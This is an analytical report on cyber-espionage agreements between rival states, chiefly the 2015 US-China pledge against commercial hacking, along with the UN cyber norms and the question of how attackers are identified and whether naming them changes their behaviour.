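American officials differed in how confidently they said China had broken its commitment. Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, said that the activity violated it. The same day, the secretaries of state and homeland security, Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), wrote more cautiously in *Joint Statement* that the United States was "concerned that this activity violates" the commitment.

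Their wording fits the evidence better. Rosenstein pointed out that many of the victims worked in industries China had chosen to promote under its Made in China 2025 policy. This suggests a motive but does not show that any Chinese company received the files. The policy covers ten broad industries, so some of the matches could be coincidence. The prosecutors also did not have to prove who benefited, because they charged the two men with identity theft and with conspiracy to commit computer intrusion and wire fraud.

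Still, the range of victims is hard to explain by national security alone. A foreign ministry or army has obvious uses for Navy personnel records, but much less use for a packaging company's data. The hackers may have collected some of it because they were already inside the provider's network, but at least part of the campaign probably violated the agreement. The Boyusec charges contained good evidence of commercial value but none of state direction. The evidence against APT10 was stronger on the state's role and weaker on commercial purpose.

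China denied the US hacking charges. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that the government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets "in any way" (Fox Business, *China calls US arrogant and selfish after hacking indictment*, 2018). China also protested formally and asked the United States to withdraw the charges (Zhou, *US fabricated cyber espionage charges, Beijing says*, 2018). Hua did not argue that China was free to steal trade secrets or that the agreement had lapsed.

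### Microsoft Exchange

In early 2021 hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server, Microsoft's email software for organizations. For most of January and February they seem to have stolen email from selected targets. The Nation Thailand's *U.S., allies accuse China of hacking Microsoft and condoning other cyberattacks* reports that in late February, shortly before Microsoft released its fix, the hackers suddenly began installing hidden access programs on apparently any Exchange server they could reach. It gives the number of affected servers as 140,000, while The Next Web's *US and allies blame China for Microsoft Exchange cyberattacks* (2021) gives it as more than 250,000.

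On 19 July the United States blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, though China had already denied responsibility. The European Union, NATO and other allies also criticized China, but the Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes This Attribution of Chinese Hacking Different* (2021) warned that differences among them could weaken the response. The United States had also raised the matter with senior Chinese officials, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S., allies accuse China of global cyber hacking campaign*.

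The American accusation over the Exchange hack did not allege a breach of the 2015 agreement, though later accounts sometimes list the hack as one. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) called it "cyber espionage" and emphasized its scale and the cost to the victims, most of them private. It did not allege that the hackers had taken the email to help Chinese companies. The hackers also broke into servers so indiscriminately that it is hard to infer what they wanted from the list of victims.

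The statement did invoke China's commitments in another case, in which the Justice Department was charging four hackers from the ministry over a campaign against governments, companies and universities in at least a dozen countries. The White House said much of this activity stood in "stark contrast" to the promises on commercial theft. The hackers' targets included Ebola vaccine research, which would be worth money to a drug company but also useful to a health ministry preparing for an outbreak.

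The White House also complained that hackers under contract to the ministry were committing extortion and theft for their own profit, in operations it called "unsanctioned". If that was right, the Chinese government had not ordered them. Whether it had "knowingly supported" them would depend on what its officials knew and whether ignoring a contractor's crimes counts as support.

### Why Salt Typhoon did not break the promise

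The Salt Typhoon intrusions into American telephone companies, which became public in 2024, did serious damage, but the 2015 agreement did not prohibit political espionage of this kind. The hackers wanted information about customers who included people in government and politics, even though the operation can look like a breach because the victims were private companies. Intelligence services collect such information to learn what a rival's officials are doing and whom they talk to.

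China could have carried out the Salt Typhoon operation without breaking the 2015 agreement. The agreement had no clause banning political espionage above some level of harm, and the United States, which also spies on foreign communications, had not asked for one. The operation would have been a violation if the hackers had copied Verizon's network designs to help a Chinese equipment maker undercut Verizon's suppliers, though theft of that kind might have done far less harm to American security than the spying did.

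### Three accounts of the breakdown

On one account, China never intended to comply. *A New Old Threat*, by Segal and Laskai, considers the possibility that Beijing "just intended to stop getting caught" while taking diplomatic credit for changes it had already planned. Soon after FireEye reported a decline in intrusions, Scott Harold of the RAND Corporation told The Cipher Brief that many observers saw China's apparent compliance as a change of tactics, probably a temporary one.

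The Trimble theft supports this account because it happened while relations were still fairly good. So does the APT10 campaign, which began before the agreement and was still going in 2018. But if China had only pretended to comply, Joyce would have had little reason to say the agreement had a marked effect. We also cannot infer what Xi intended from a few thefts, since officials or contractors lower down may have ignored him.

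A second explanation is the trade war. Ross Rustici of the security company Cybereason argued in C4ISRNET that China made the promise because it feared sanctions or tariffs, and that it had less to lose by hacking once Trump imposed tariffs anyway. Segal and Laskai add that Chinese hackers increased their attacks elsewhere in 2015, particularly in Southeast Asia, which suggests that their restraint toward the United States depended on diplomacy.

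The dates only partly fit this account. Joyce's "past year" began around November 2017, several months before the tariffs, although the investigation that led to them was already under way. The trade war also cannot explain the Trimble theft or any of the hacking that the Section 301 report had already described. And China still had something to gain from restraint, because the Trump administration, according to Segal and Laskai, demanded an end to state hacking of companies before it would ease the trade war. Chinese leaders may not have believed that it would do so.

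The third account is that China moved the hacking from its army to the Ministry of State Security. The officers whom the United States charged in 2014 belonged to the army, while later cases involved the ministry or contractors whom researchers linked to it. Segal and Laskai describe the army's hackers as relatively noisy and the ministry's as more skilled. The handover would have caused a temporary drop in activity and left the United States with fewer incidents to trace to China. Meyers suggested that the agreement itself may have encouraged the use of contractors such as Boyusec.

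This is what we would expect if Xi's reform of the army caused much of the earlier decline, with military units cutting back while civilian intelligence carried on. The later indictments also revealed intrusions in months when FireEye's graph showed few, which would also make sense if some hackers had merely become harder to detect. APT10's method, for example, was well suited to hiding.

The army may not have handed its hacking over to the ministry, though. Prosecutors dated the Boyusec conspiracy to 2011 and APT10's activity to 2006, so these hackers were at work long before the army withdrew. They were not always discreet, either, as the Exchange hack showed. The indictments are also a small sample chosen by prosecutors, so they cannot show how much of the army's former activity the ministry replaced.

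The most likely explanation combines parts of the last two accounts. The army did much less commercial hacking, hackers connected to the ministry continued, and worsening relations from 2017 onward removed a reason to restrain them. The evidence for deception from the start is weaker.

### A promise that neither side withdrew

Neither government formally withdrew from the agreement. In December 2018, when the American accusations were at their strongest, Pompeo and Nielsen urged China to abide by its commitment, and the White House was still citing China's promises in July 2021.

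Compliance declined while the agreement formally remained in place, so it is misleading to give a particular date for its collapse. A political commitment needs no withdrawal procedure, and neither side had much reason to announce an end. The United States had kept its power to impose sanctions, so it would have gained nothing by leaving and would have lost a standard by which to accuse China. China could deny each accusation with little consequence, whereas withdrawing would have looked like an admission of guilt.

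The cooperation that the two governments had promised was more fragile than the ban on theft because it required people to keep doing things, such as answering a hotline. The ban could remain in force on paper even if nobody did anything. By November 2018 Segal was asking whether the two countries could still work together on cybercrime.

### Commercial hacking in 2025 and 2026

Public evidence on the amount of Chinese commercial hacking is weaker now than in 2016. FireEye's monthly count ended that May, and no comparable public series seems to have replaced it. Accusations continue, and *Comments to USTR Section 301 China's Implementation of POA Commitments* (2025), a submission to the US Trade Representative by the Washington think tank ITIF, includes a summary of ITIF's recent work on Chinese economic espionage. But economic espionage also includes theft by employees and recruited agents,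 so such accusations do not show whether hacking has increased.

ITIF wrote for an investigation into a different agreement, the trade deal that the two countries signed in January 2020. Neither government appears to have made much public use of the 2015 agreement in 2025 or 2026.

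## What became of the UN cyber norms and other pacts between rivals?

Governments still use the eleven UN norms of 2015. UN members reaffirmed all of them in July 2025 and have since set up a permanent body to discuss them. But the norms have done little to protect power grids and other critical infrastructure, and none bans espionage. Rivals have also made several smaller pacts since 2013. These worked best when they called for an action the other side could see, such as a warning message or an arrest.

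### How the UN arrived at eleven norms

The UN talks began in 1998 with a Russian proposal for a binding agreement on cybersecurity. In *UN Norms*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, James Lewis argues that Russia wanted to constrain the United States in a technology where Russia was far behind. Lewis, who served as a consultant to the UN's experts in 2015, adds that the United States and its allies have distrusted the idea of a treaty partly because it came from Russia.

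The UN General Assembly gave the subject of cyber norms to small groups of government experts, who worked by consensus and could only make recommendations. The first group, formed in 2004, failed because of American opposition. The third agreed in 2013 that international law applies online and that states must not use proxies to commit acts it forbids.

The fourth group wrote the norms. Its experts came from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and they finished in June 2015. These norms from the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) matter most for relations between rivals:

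- A state should not conduct or knowingly support an operation that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or stops it from serving the public, if the operation violates international law.
- A state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts online.
- A state should respond when another country asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure, including an attack that comes from the first state's territory.
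- States should protect the integrity of the supply chain for digital products, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools.
- States should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

Under the norm closest to a limit on spying, states should respect UN resolutions on privacy that the General Assembly adopted after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. The norm doesn't forbid governments to break into each other's computers and copy data. Lewis writes that UN negotiators routinely leave out espionage because the major powers refuse to discuss it. The United States promoted a ban on commercial hacking, but the ban was apparently not among the three norms it had proposed to the UN group of experts, Just Security noted before the group finished its work.

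The infrastructure norm also has a large exception, because it covers only operations that violate international law. The experts added that norms do not prohibit anything the law otherwise allows. For example, a country at war might shut down an enemy port by hacking its cranes. If the enemy's army was using the port, the attack might be lawful, in which case the norm would not forbid it.

Governments have not agreed on a list of critical infrastructure, so each state decides for itself what to include. The United States names 16 sectors, including communications and the defense industry, so it regards a very large part of its economy as protected. Other countries have not accepted that list.

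### The failure of 2017

The General Assembly asked a fifth group, from 25 countries, to study how international law applies online. The group broke up on 23 June 2017 without a report. Western governments had wanted it to confirm that the laws of war apply to hacking during a war, and that states may use force in self-defense against a cyberattack as serious as an armed attack and take countermeasures against lesser violations.

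A countermeasure is a normally illegal act that becomes lawful as a response to another state's illegal act. For example, if a foreign agency unlawfully disabled a country's tax system, the victim might break into the agency's servers to make it stop.

Cuba was the only objector to publish its reasons, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017). Cuba complained that the draft equated malicious hacking with armed attack, and that applying the laws of war would "legitimize a scenario of war and military actions". The Cipher Brief's *Geopolitics Eclipses International Law* reports that Russian and Chinese experts also opposed any mention of self-defense. In *Explanation of Position* (2017), the American expert, Markoff, replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to think they could act online "with no limits or constraints on their actions".

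The legal objections were weak. The International Court of Justice has said that the right of self-defense applies whatever weapon the attacker uses, and the laws of war apply to a conflict no matter who started it. Just Security suspected that the objectors wanted to deny Western countries a legal justification for responding to the objectors' own hacking.

Cuba's better argument was practical. A country can use these rights only if it can identify its attacker, and few countries can do that as well as the United States. This helps explain why a weaker country would not want to endorse a list of remedies that mainly its rivals could use, although Just Security called the argument irrelevant to what the law is.

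CFR's *The Year in Review* (2017) gives two accounts of the collapse. In one, the experts had agreed on about 95% of the report before Cuba refused at the last minute. In the other, their positions were irreconcilable from the start. The second is more convincing, because the experts had already fought over self-defense in 2013 and 2015. In 2015 they got past this by noting that the UN Charter applies "in its entirety", which includes the right of self-defense without naming it.

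By 2017, governments broadly agreed on what hackers should leave alone. They disagreed about what a victim could do in response, and therefore about how to enforce the norms. Markoff said the group had also made progress on carrying out the norms, but that work was lost with the rest of the report.

### Recovery and a permanent forum

The General Assembly next set up two groups on the same subject. Russia sponsored one that was open to every UN member, and the United States sponsored the other, for experts from 25 countries. Both groups adopted reports by consensus in 2021.

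The experts settled part of the 2017 dispute. They referred to international humanitarian law (the laws of war) by name and said that it applies only in armed conflict. They added that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict", which answered Cuba's complaint in nearly the same words, although Cuba had no seat in this group. They kept the indirect 2015 wording on self-defense.

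A second open group worked from 2021 to 2025, through most of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. Its members still reached consensus on 11 July 2025, and the UN's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirmed all eleven norms. Lewis observes that it contained little that was new. Governments proposed two further norms, on access to technology and on countermeasures, but adopted neither. They mentioned binding obligations only as something they might develop later, "if appropriate".

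The group's most practical achievement was a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. It opened in May 2024, and the UN secretariat sends everyone in it a test message every six months. More than 115 states had joined by July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session*, but more than a third of UN members had not.

The 2025 report also created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. It works in five-year cycles and decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. At its first meeting, in March 2026, members argued about who should appoint the officials leading its two working groups. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that the European Union, Japan, Egypt and many others supported the chair's approach. Russia led the opposition, with support from Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua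 and Cuba.

The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had the officials in place by the first full session, on 20–24 July 2026. Members agreed on agendas for 2026 and 2027 but remained divided over who else may take part. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied. A single government could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the excluded organizations run networks or investigate attacks, so they know things about the threats that diplomats do not.

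Russia again asked for legally binding agreements at the session, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that favors such agreements. Russia also proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices. interface's *From launch to delivery* describes the same two camps as in earlier years, with Russia and China on one side and Western governments on the other. The working groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. One will discuss threats to critical infrastructure, and the other how to help countries protect it.

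### The 2015 blackout in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in three regions of Ukraine.

Months earlier, the hackers had entered the networks of three electricity distributors by sending infected email attachments, and had stolen the passwords that employees used to log in remotely. On the day of the attack, they took control of the operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also overwrote the software in devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, so employees could not close the breakers remotely. They flooded a call center with fake calls as well. Engineers had to drive to the substations and restore the power by hand, which took up to six hours.

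The attack was deliberate and it stopped a public service, as the norm describes. It is less clear that it violated international law, because Russia was already involved in the fighting in eastern Ukraine and the laws of war sometimes allow an army to attack a power supply. That defense would be hard to make for a blackout that hit ordinary households far from the front, and Russia did not try to make it, because it denied any involvement.

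Ukraine accused Russia almost immediately, but its partners took years to do the same. Britain publicly blamed Russian military intelligence in February 2020, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers that October. By then hackers had attacked the grid a second time, in December 2016, and blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Other governments could have cited the norm to condemn the first attack while it was still recent, but they didn't.

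### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, four days after the UN experts failed to agree, hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya. They had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes, and sent NotPetya to its customers as a software update. It scrambled the data on each computer and spread to others on the same network. The screen showed a ransom demand, but paying it did not bring the data back.

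The program disrupted Ukrainian banks, hospitals, an airport and the radiation monitoring at Chernobyl. It also spread through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to stop work at port terminals in several countries. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

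NotPetya's damage inside Ukraine also clearly broke the infrastructure norm. It is less clear whether the damage elsewhere did, because the norm covers only intentional harm. The hackers probably didn't plan to close ports in other countries, and the program even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. They were reckless to release a program that spread by itself and that they could not recall, but the norm doesn't mention recklessness. That is a serious gap in a rule about software that can copy itself.

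The attack also shows how loosely governments on both sides treated the other norms. The hijacked update was the kind of supply-chain tampering the experts wanted states to prevent. NotPetya also used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency to spread. The agency had reportedly known about the underlying Windows flaw for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after it lost control of the tool. That delay did not clearly breach the norm on reporting flaws, which only calls for governments to "encourage" the practice.

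### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that US agencies believe is preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis, may be the most dangerous of the three cases, but it is the weakest case for a violation of the infrastructure norm. A violation requires damage or a loss of service, and the group is not publicly known to have caused either, so the norm would apply only after an attack had done harm.

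Lewis proposes filling this gap with a new norm against placing malware on another state's infrastructure in peacetime for later use. The norm would be valuable if governments kept to it, because an attacker starting from nothing in a crisis would need more time. But governments would find it hard to check compliance, because access for sabotage can look the same as access for spying, which the norms permit.

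Neither side is in a strong position to demand such a rule. China denies being behind Volt Typhoon, but according to *The Wall Street Journal*, Chinese officials at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as an indirect admission. In 2019, American officials told *The New York Times* that the United States had placed malware in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning.

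### The case for and against the norms

The strongest evidence for the norms is that rivals continue to endorse them. Since 2015, a government whose power grid is attacked has been able to point to a standard that Russia and China accepted, and accused governments usually deny the facts instead of defending the conduct. This makes it easier for other countries to condemn an attack together. For example, the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records Romania's statement at the July 2026 session that it had joined other EU members and allies a week earlier in condemning hostile activity by groups under Russian control. The contact directory may also help, especially for small countries that have never had a direct line to a foreign cyber agency.

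Lewis cites a hopeful precedent, the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement under which governments restrict exports of missile technology. Its members check on one another by sharing intelligence, and they have rarely broken the rules. But they also agree that the spread of missiles is dangerous, whereas the main cyber powers do not see their own hacking that way. Lewis writes that no major power is willing to renounce offensive operations.

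Critics say the norms require little of the countries most likely to break them. Lewis calls the lack of accountability their chief problem. A proposed UN checklist for carrying them out includes steps as modest as acknowledging that a message has arrived. Most countries in the contact directory have no quarrel with one another, so better communication among them does little to prevent a conflict between the United States and China. During the Cold War, rivals reassured each other by announcing military exercises in advance. Hackers cannot announce their operations because a warning would give the target time to fix the vulnerability.

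Lewis also argues that governments lack the motive they had after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when fear of nuclear war pushed the United States and the Soviet Union into decades of negotiations. No cyberattack has frightened leaders that much. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, concludes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced efforts to agree on norms.

The norms have helped governments describe and condemn attacks, but there is much less evidence that they have prevented any. There is no well-known case of a government calling off an operation because of the norms, although such a decision would probably stay secret. No major power is known to have blacked out another's cities, but fear of retaliation explains this at least as well as the norms do, since Russia's clearest violations were against Ukraine, which was much less able to retaliate.

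### The US-Russia hotline

At the G8 summit in June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three ways for their governments to communicate about cyber incidents, but neither promised to stop any kind of hacking. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malware. The nuclear risk reduction centers, which had carried messages about missiles since the 1980s, would also take questions about hacking. A direct phone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

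After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended the working group that was supposed to build on these measures. But the channel between the nuclear centers stayed open, and on 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering with the presidential election.

The warning came months after Russian military intelligence had stolen Democratic Party emails, and WikiLeaks kept publishing some of them until the week of the vote. American officials reported no attempt to change vote counts on election day. The warning may have helped prevent one, but it is not clear that Russia had planned any.

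The channel lasted because it required little of either government. The centers already had people on duty at all hours for nuclear business, and neither government had to give up an operation or admit anything. For the same reason, a working hotline is almost no evidence of whether either side is showing restraint.

### The Russia-China pact

In May 2015 Russia and China signed an agreement on information security that newspapers called a cyber nonaggression pact. Each promised not to carry out computer attacks or other unlawful interference against the other's information resources. The agreement was legally binding, unlike the US-China agreement that followed in September.

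After this pact, Kaspersky reported a rise in Chinese hacking of Russia's defense, nuclear and aviation industries, from 72 attacks in 2015 to 194 in the first seven months of 2016. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and Kaspersky could see only the networks it protected. China could also argue that spying is not a computer attack. But Russian officials can hardly have wanted a pact that let China triple its hacking of these industries.

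The hacking apparently continued. In 2022 the Israeli company Check Point reported that Chinese hackers had targeted Russian defense research institutes. In 2025 *The New York Times* described an internal document in which Russia's security service called China "the enemy" and worried about Chinese spying.

Russia has not publicly accused China of breaking the agreement, and both governments still describe their partnership as close. Since 2022 Russia has depended on Chinese trade to withstand Western sanctions, and a public dispute could put that trade at risk. Both governments also valued the pact's other purpose, cooperating against the use of the internet to stir up political unrest. The pact therefore survived as a sign of friendship but did little to limit espionage, and making it legally binding had no visible effect.

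### China's other promises on commercial hacking

China later repeated the promise it had made to the United States in September 2015. It gave Britain a similar commitment that October, during Xi Jinping's state visit to London. In November, the leaders of the G20 adopted the same principle, declaring that "no country should conduct or support" hacking to steal business secrets for competitive advantage. China made similar promises to Australia in April 2017 and to Canada that June.

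The main evidence of a breach is APT10's campaign against service providers and their clients, which began before China made the first of these promises and continued afterward. When the United States charged two alleged members in December 2018, Britain said the activity went against China's commitments to Britain and the G20. Australia also publicly criticized China and cited the 2017 promise. Canada also blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state. China denied the accusations.

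The campaign probably broke these promises, but this is not certain because, as in the American case, nobody has shown publicly which Chinese companies received the stolen files. There is also no separate count of intrusions for Britain, Australia or Canada, so Chinese hacking may have declined there for a time without anyone noticing.

China's promises to Britain and Canada were probably weaker than its promise to the United States because it had less reason to expect punishment for breaking them. The Obama administration had been preparing sanctions when Xi agreed to its terms. Britain was courting Chinese investment and calling the relationship a "golden era", and Canada was exploring a trade deal, so China could use the promises to improve relations with both.

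Lewis suggests another cause, which applies to every promise with this wording. The governments had not agreed on what the wording covered. China argued that stealing commercial technology to build up its industry was a matter of national security. On that view, copying a foreign battery design could be legitimate espionage, and very little would count as theft for purely commercial gain.

Repeating the promise still had one benefit, because in December 2018 Britain and Australia could complain that China had broken its word to them as well as to the United States. This made the accusation harder to dismiss as part of the American trade war, though it did not stop the hacking.

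### Biden, Putin and the REvil arrests

In May 2021 a criminal gang shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Weeks later another gang, REvil, attacked JBS, the world's largest meat company. Both gangs were believed to operate from Russia. At a summit in Geneva that June, Joe Biden gave Putin a list of the 16 sectors that the United States had designated as critical infrastructure and said they should be off limits to attack. The presidents agreed that their experts would discuss what should be off limits and follow up on particular attacks. The presidents did not sign a text, and Putin did not publicly accept the list.

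The early results were poor. On 2 July REvil attacked customers of Kaseya, an American software company, and locked the computers of up to 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin a week later and told him to act. REvil's websites soon went offline, for reasons that remain unclear. In September a senior FBI official said there was no sign that Russia was cracking down on the gangs.

The experts kept meeting, and the United States gave Russia information about specific suspects. On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service announced it had raided 25 addresses, detained 14 members of REvil and seized cash and luxury cars. It said it had acted at the request of the United States. American officials welcomed the arrests and said one of the men was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

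This promise produced the most visible cooperation of any in this period. The Americans could judge Russian intentions by naming a suspect and seeing whether the police arrested him. The gangs were also criminals whom Russia could give up without losing an intelligence operation.

But the timing suggests Russia wanted something in return. It made the arrests while it was preparing for war, with more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and negotiating with the United States about European security. Hackers defaced dozens of Ukrainian government websites the night before the arrests, and Ukraine blamed Russia.

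Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. That April a Russian official said the United States had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel. The invasion ended the cooperation even though neither side had accused the other of breaking the understandings on ransomware. The arrangement depended on regular contact between a few officials, which the United States was no longer willing to continue.

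The Russian courts went ahead with less evidence than they might have had. They convicted eight of the REvil suspects in 2024 and 2025, mainly of payment card fraud and not of the attacks Biden had complained about. The last four received five-year sentences but went free because they had already spent most of that time in jail.

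## How are violators identified, and does naming them work?

Investigators can often work out which country a hacking group operates from, and sometimes which agency employs it. They can rarely show what the government ordered, which is what most of the promises depend on. Public exposure has interrupted some groups for weeks or months, but there is little evidence that it persuades governments to stop.

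### From an intrusion to a government

To blame a government for an intrusion, investigators link the intrusion to others by the same group, identify the organization behind the group, and ask whether the government ordered or tolerated the hacking. In the best-known public example, *APT1* (2013), Mandiant accused Unit 61398 of the Chinese army of stealing from foreign companies. APT1 was Mandiant's name for a group that had broken into at least 141 organizations since 2006.

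Mandiant compared the first step to investigating a series of burglaries, in which a detective may recognize one thief's way of opening a safe. Hackers leave behind email addresses, file names and pieces of code, and these traces are useful if few other people could have left them. APT1 used HTRAN, a tool for relaying connections through other computers, but its presence proved almost nothing because anyone could download it. Two programs for stealing email were better evidence because Mandiant had never seen another group use them. Even a custom-made program is not enough by itself to identify a group, because groups share software and staff. One APT1 programmer, who called himself SuperHard, wrote tools that other groups also used.

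APT1 hid its location by working through computers it had taken over in other countries. Mandiant observed the hackers logging in to these machines 1,905 times in two years. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, 817 of them in China, and in 97% of the sessions the keyboard was set to Simplified Chinese. A hacker elsewhere could have faked both signs, but would have had to do so for years. The hackers also made mistakes in their false identities. One who registered a web domain listed an address in "Yellow Spring, Ohio", misspelling Yellow Springs, and gave a Chinese phone number.

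The evidence linking APT1 to Unit 61398 was circumstantial. Two of the four Shanghai networks the hackers used served Pudong, the district where the unit was headquartered. The unit recruited people with computer skills and good English, and 87% of APT1's victims were headquartered in English-speaking countries. Mandiant also found an internal China Telecom memo about providing the unit with fiber-optic connections for national defense. But Pudong has millions of residents, and Mandiant traced the hackers to the district's networks, not to the unit's building.

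Mandiant thought it possible, but unlikely, that a second secret organization with the same mission and similar resources was working "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". The American indictment of 2014 made this even less likely, because it charged officers of the unit, including a hacker Mandiant had already exposed under his nickname, UglyGorilla. But none of the officers has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

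Mandiant had weaker evidence for the government's role. In 2010 it wrote that there was no way to tell how far the Chinese government was involved. By 2013 it argued that senior Communist Party members must have directed the campaign, because the army answers to the party's Central Military Commission. This inference from an organization chart assumes that officers did only what their superiors wanted. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that reviewed the evidence, accepted that an organized unit was working from Pudong, but inferred only that the unit probably had at least tacit approval.

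Showing that a country broke the 2015 promise also requires proof of a commercial purpose, which is harder to establish than the country responsible. The 2014 indictment implied that the hackers had passed SolarWorld's files to Chinese solar exporters. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute told MIT Technology Review that about 400 companies fit that description. Porter writes in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (2017) that analysts disagree much more about the purpose of an intrusion than about the country behind it.

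Orders are just as hard to trace in other cases. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that American prosecutors have charged Russian officers over NotPetya, but that nobody has documented who approved a program that could spread beyond Ukraine. There is also no public record of who authorized Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, although the technical evidence is strong.

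Uncertainty about which of a government's hacking groups carried out an attack does not matter to a promise between governments, because the government is equally responsible either way. In January 2022, hackers used a program called WhisperGate to destroy data in Ukraine. Analysts agreed that Russian military intelligence was responsible but disagreed about which of its hacking groups had done it. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) attributes the difficulty of identifying the group to a lack of signatures and to false flags, which are traces that hackers plant to mislead investigators.

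### How long intrusions go unnoticed

APT1 stayed in its victims' networks for an average of 356 days, based on the 91 victims for which Mandiant could measure the duration. The longest intrusion lasted almost five years.

Most intrusions are now discovered much sooner than they used to be, but espionage still tends to go unnoticed for months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intrusion Mandiant investigated in 2025 had gone unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. That figure includes ransomware gangs, which reveal themselves when they demand payment. For espionage the median was 122 days. Hackers who used BRICKSTORM, a program that hides on network equipment most security software cannot monitor, stayed for nearly 400 days. None of these figures include intrusions that nobody has found. Victims were the first to notice the intrusion in only 52% of cases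 and learned of it from someone else in the rest.

A promise that relies on complaints is weakened by the delay in discovering intrusions. Four months without a complaint after a signing are weak evidence that the other side is complying, because a typical intrusion would not have been discovered yet. Evidence also disappears, since many organizations delete their network logs after 90 days. Suppose two governments sign a promise in March and a company finds hackers in its network the following February. Its logs go back only to November, so it cannot show whether they broke in before or after the signing. The accused government could say the intrusion came from an operation that began before the signing.

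Governments then take time to decide whom to blame and whether to do so publicly. Hackers broke into Germany's air traffic control agency in August 2024, and journalists soon suspected Russia. The German government did not officially blame APT28, a group in Russian military intelligence, until 2025, according to *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026). In a case of commercial theft, a competitor might be manufacturing the stolen design before the victim's government complained.

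Quiet theft is also less likely to lead to a public accusation. *The Attribution Dividend*, a paper from the German research institute SWP, finds that governments have concentrated on publicly attributing sabotage, perhaps because the public can see the damage and demands a response.

### What security companies can contribute

Intelligence agencies can draw on intercepted messages and informants as well as technical traces, but they may keep a finding secret to protect those sources. Kuehn (2023) notes that governments often choose not to name a state they believe responsible, whereas companies study attacks to help their customers defend themselves. Mandiant used no classified information in its APT1 report, so it could publish its evidence. It released more than 3,000 technical indicators that other organizations could search for in their own networks. But publication warned the hackers,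 and Mandiant expected them to change their methods and become harder to follow.

Companies can also publish evidence that a government is keeping its word. Porter, FireEye's former chief intelligence strategist, argued that the company's data had provided such evidence for the 2015 agreement. An internal FireEye study found a sharp drop in Chinese hacking of companies that did genetic research. Over half of the Fortune 500 were FireEye customers. Porter admitted that some hackers might have become stealthier, but thought that theft on the earlier scale could not have continued unnoticed. He argued that without public evidence of the decline, a few ambiguous incidents could have dominated the American debate.

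This service is valuable when there are no inspectors. But Porter also described a "rapid drop-off" after the agreement, even though most of the decline in FireEye's figures came before it.

The usual objection is that these companies have customers and governments to please. Mandiant sold protection against the hackers it was exposing, and its report promoted its own products and opened by quoting an American congressman who wanted to confront Beijing. But commercial interest does not always determine what companies publish, since FireEye reported a decline in hacking that hurt its own sales. Companies' choice of which hackers to expose is a more serious problem. American companies publish far more about Chinese and Russian groups than about American ones. Kaspersky, a Russian company, described the Equation Group, widely thought to be part of the US National Security Agency, in 2015. The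 conflict of interest is greater when the accuser is also the victim, as Anthropic was when it accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models.

Other companies can check an internet address or a piece of malicious code no matter who publishes it, so technical findings are fairly trustworthy when competitors from several countries agree on them. They have no similar way to check a claim about what a government intended.

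### Does exposure change behavior?

Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), by nine graduate students, is the most detailed comparison among the available studies. The students compared the timelines of known operations by well-known hacking groups from four countries, plus one criminal gang, with the dates of major exposures. They counted only exposures that revealed something hard to replace, such as a group's tools or its members' names. They then interviewed experts from companies, government and universities to check their conclusions.

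| Group | Suspected backer | Exposure | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT1 | Chinese army | Mandiant report, 2013 | Stopped for 33 days; back to normal after 153 |
| APT1 | Chinese army | US indictment, 2014 | Disappeared |
| APT10 | Chinese civilian intelligence | Company report, 2017 | Paused for 7 to 10 weeks |
| APT10 | Chinese civilian intelligence | US indictment, 2018 | Disappeared |
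| APT28 | Russian military intelligence | US indictment, 2018 | Paused for about three months |
| APT29 | Russian civilian intelligence | Several company reports | No clear effect |
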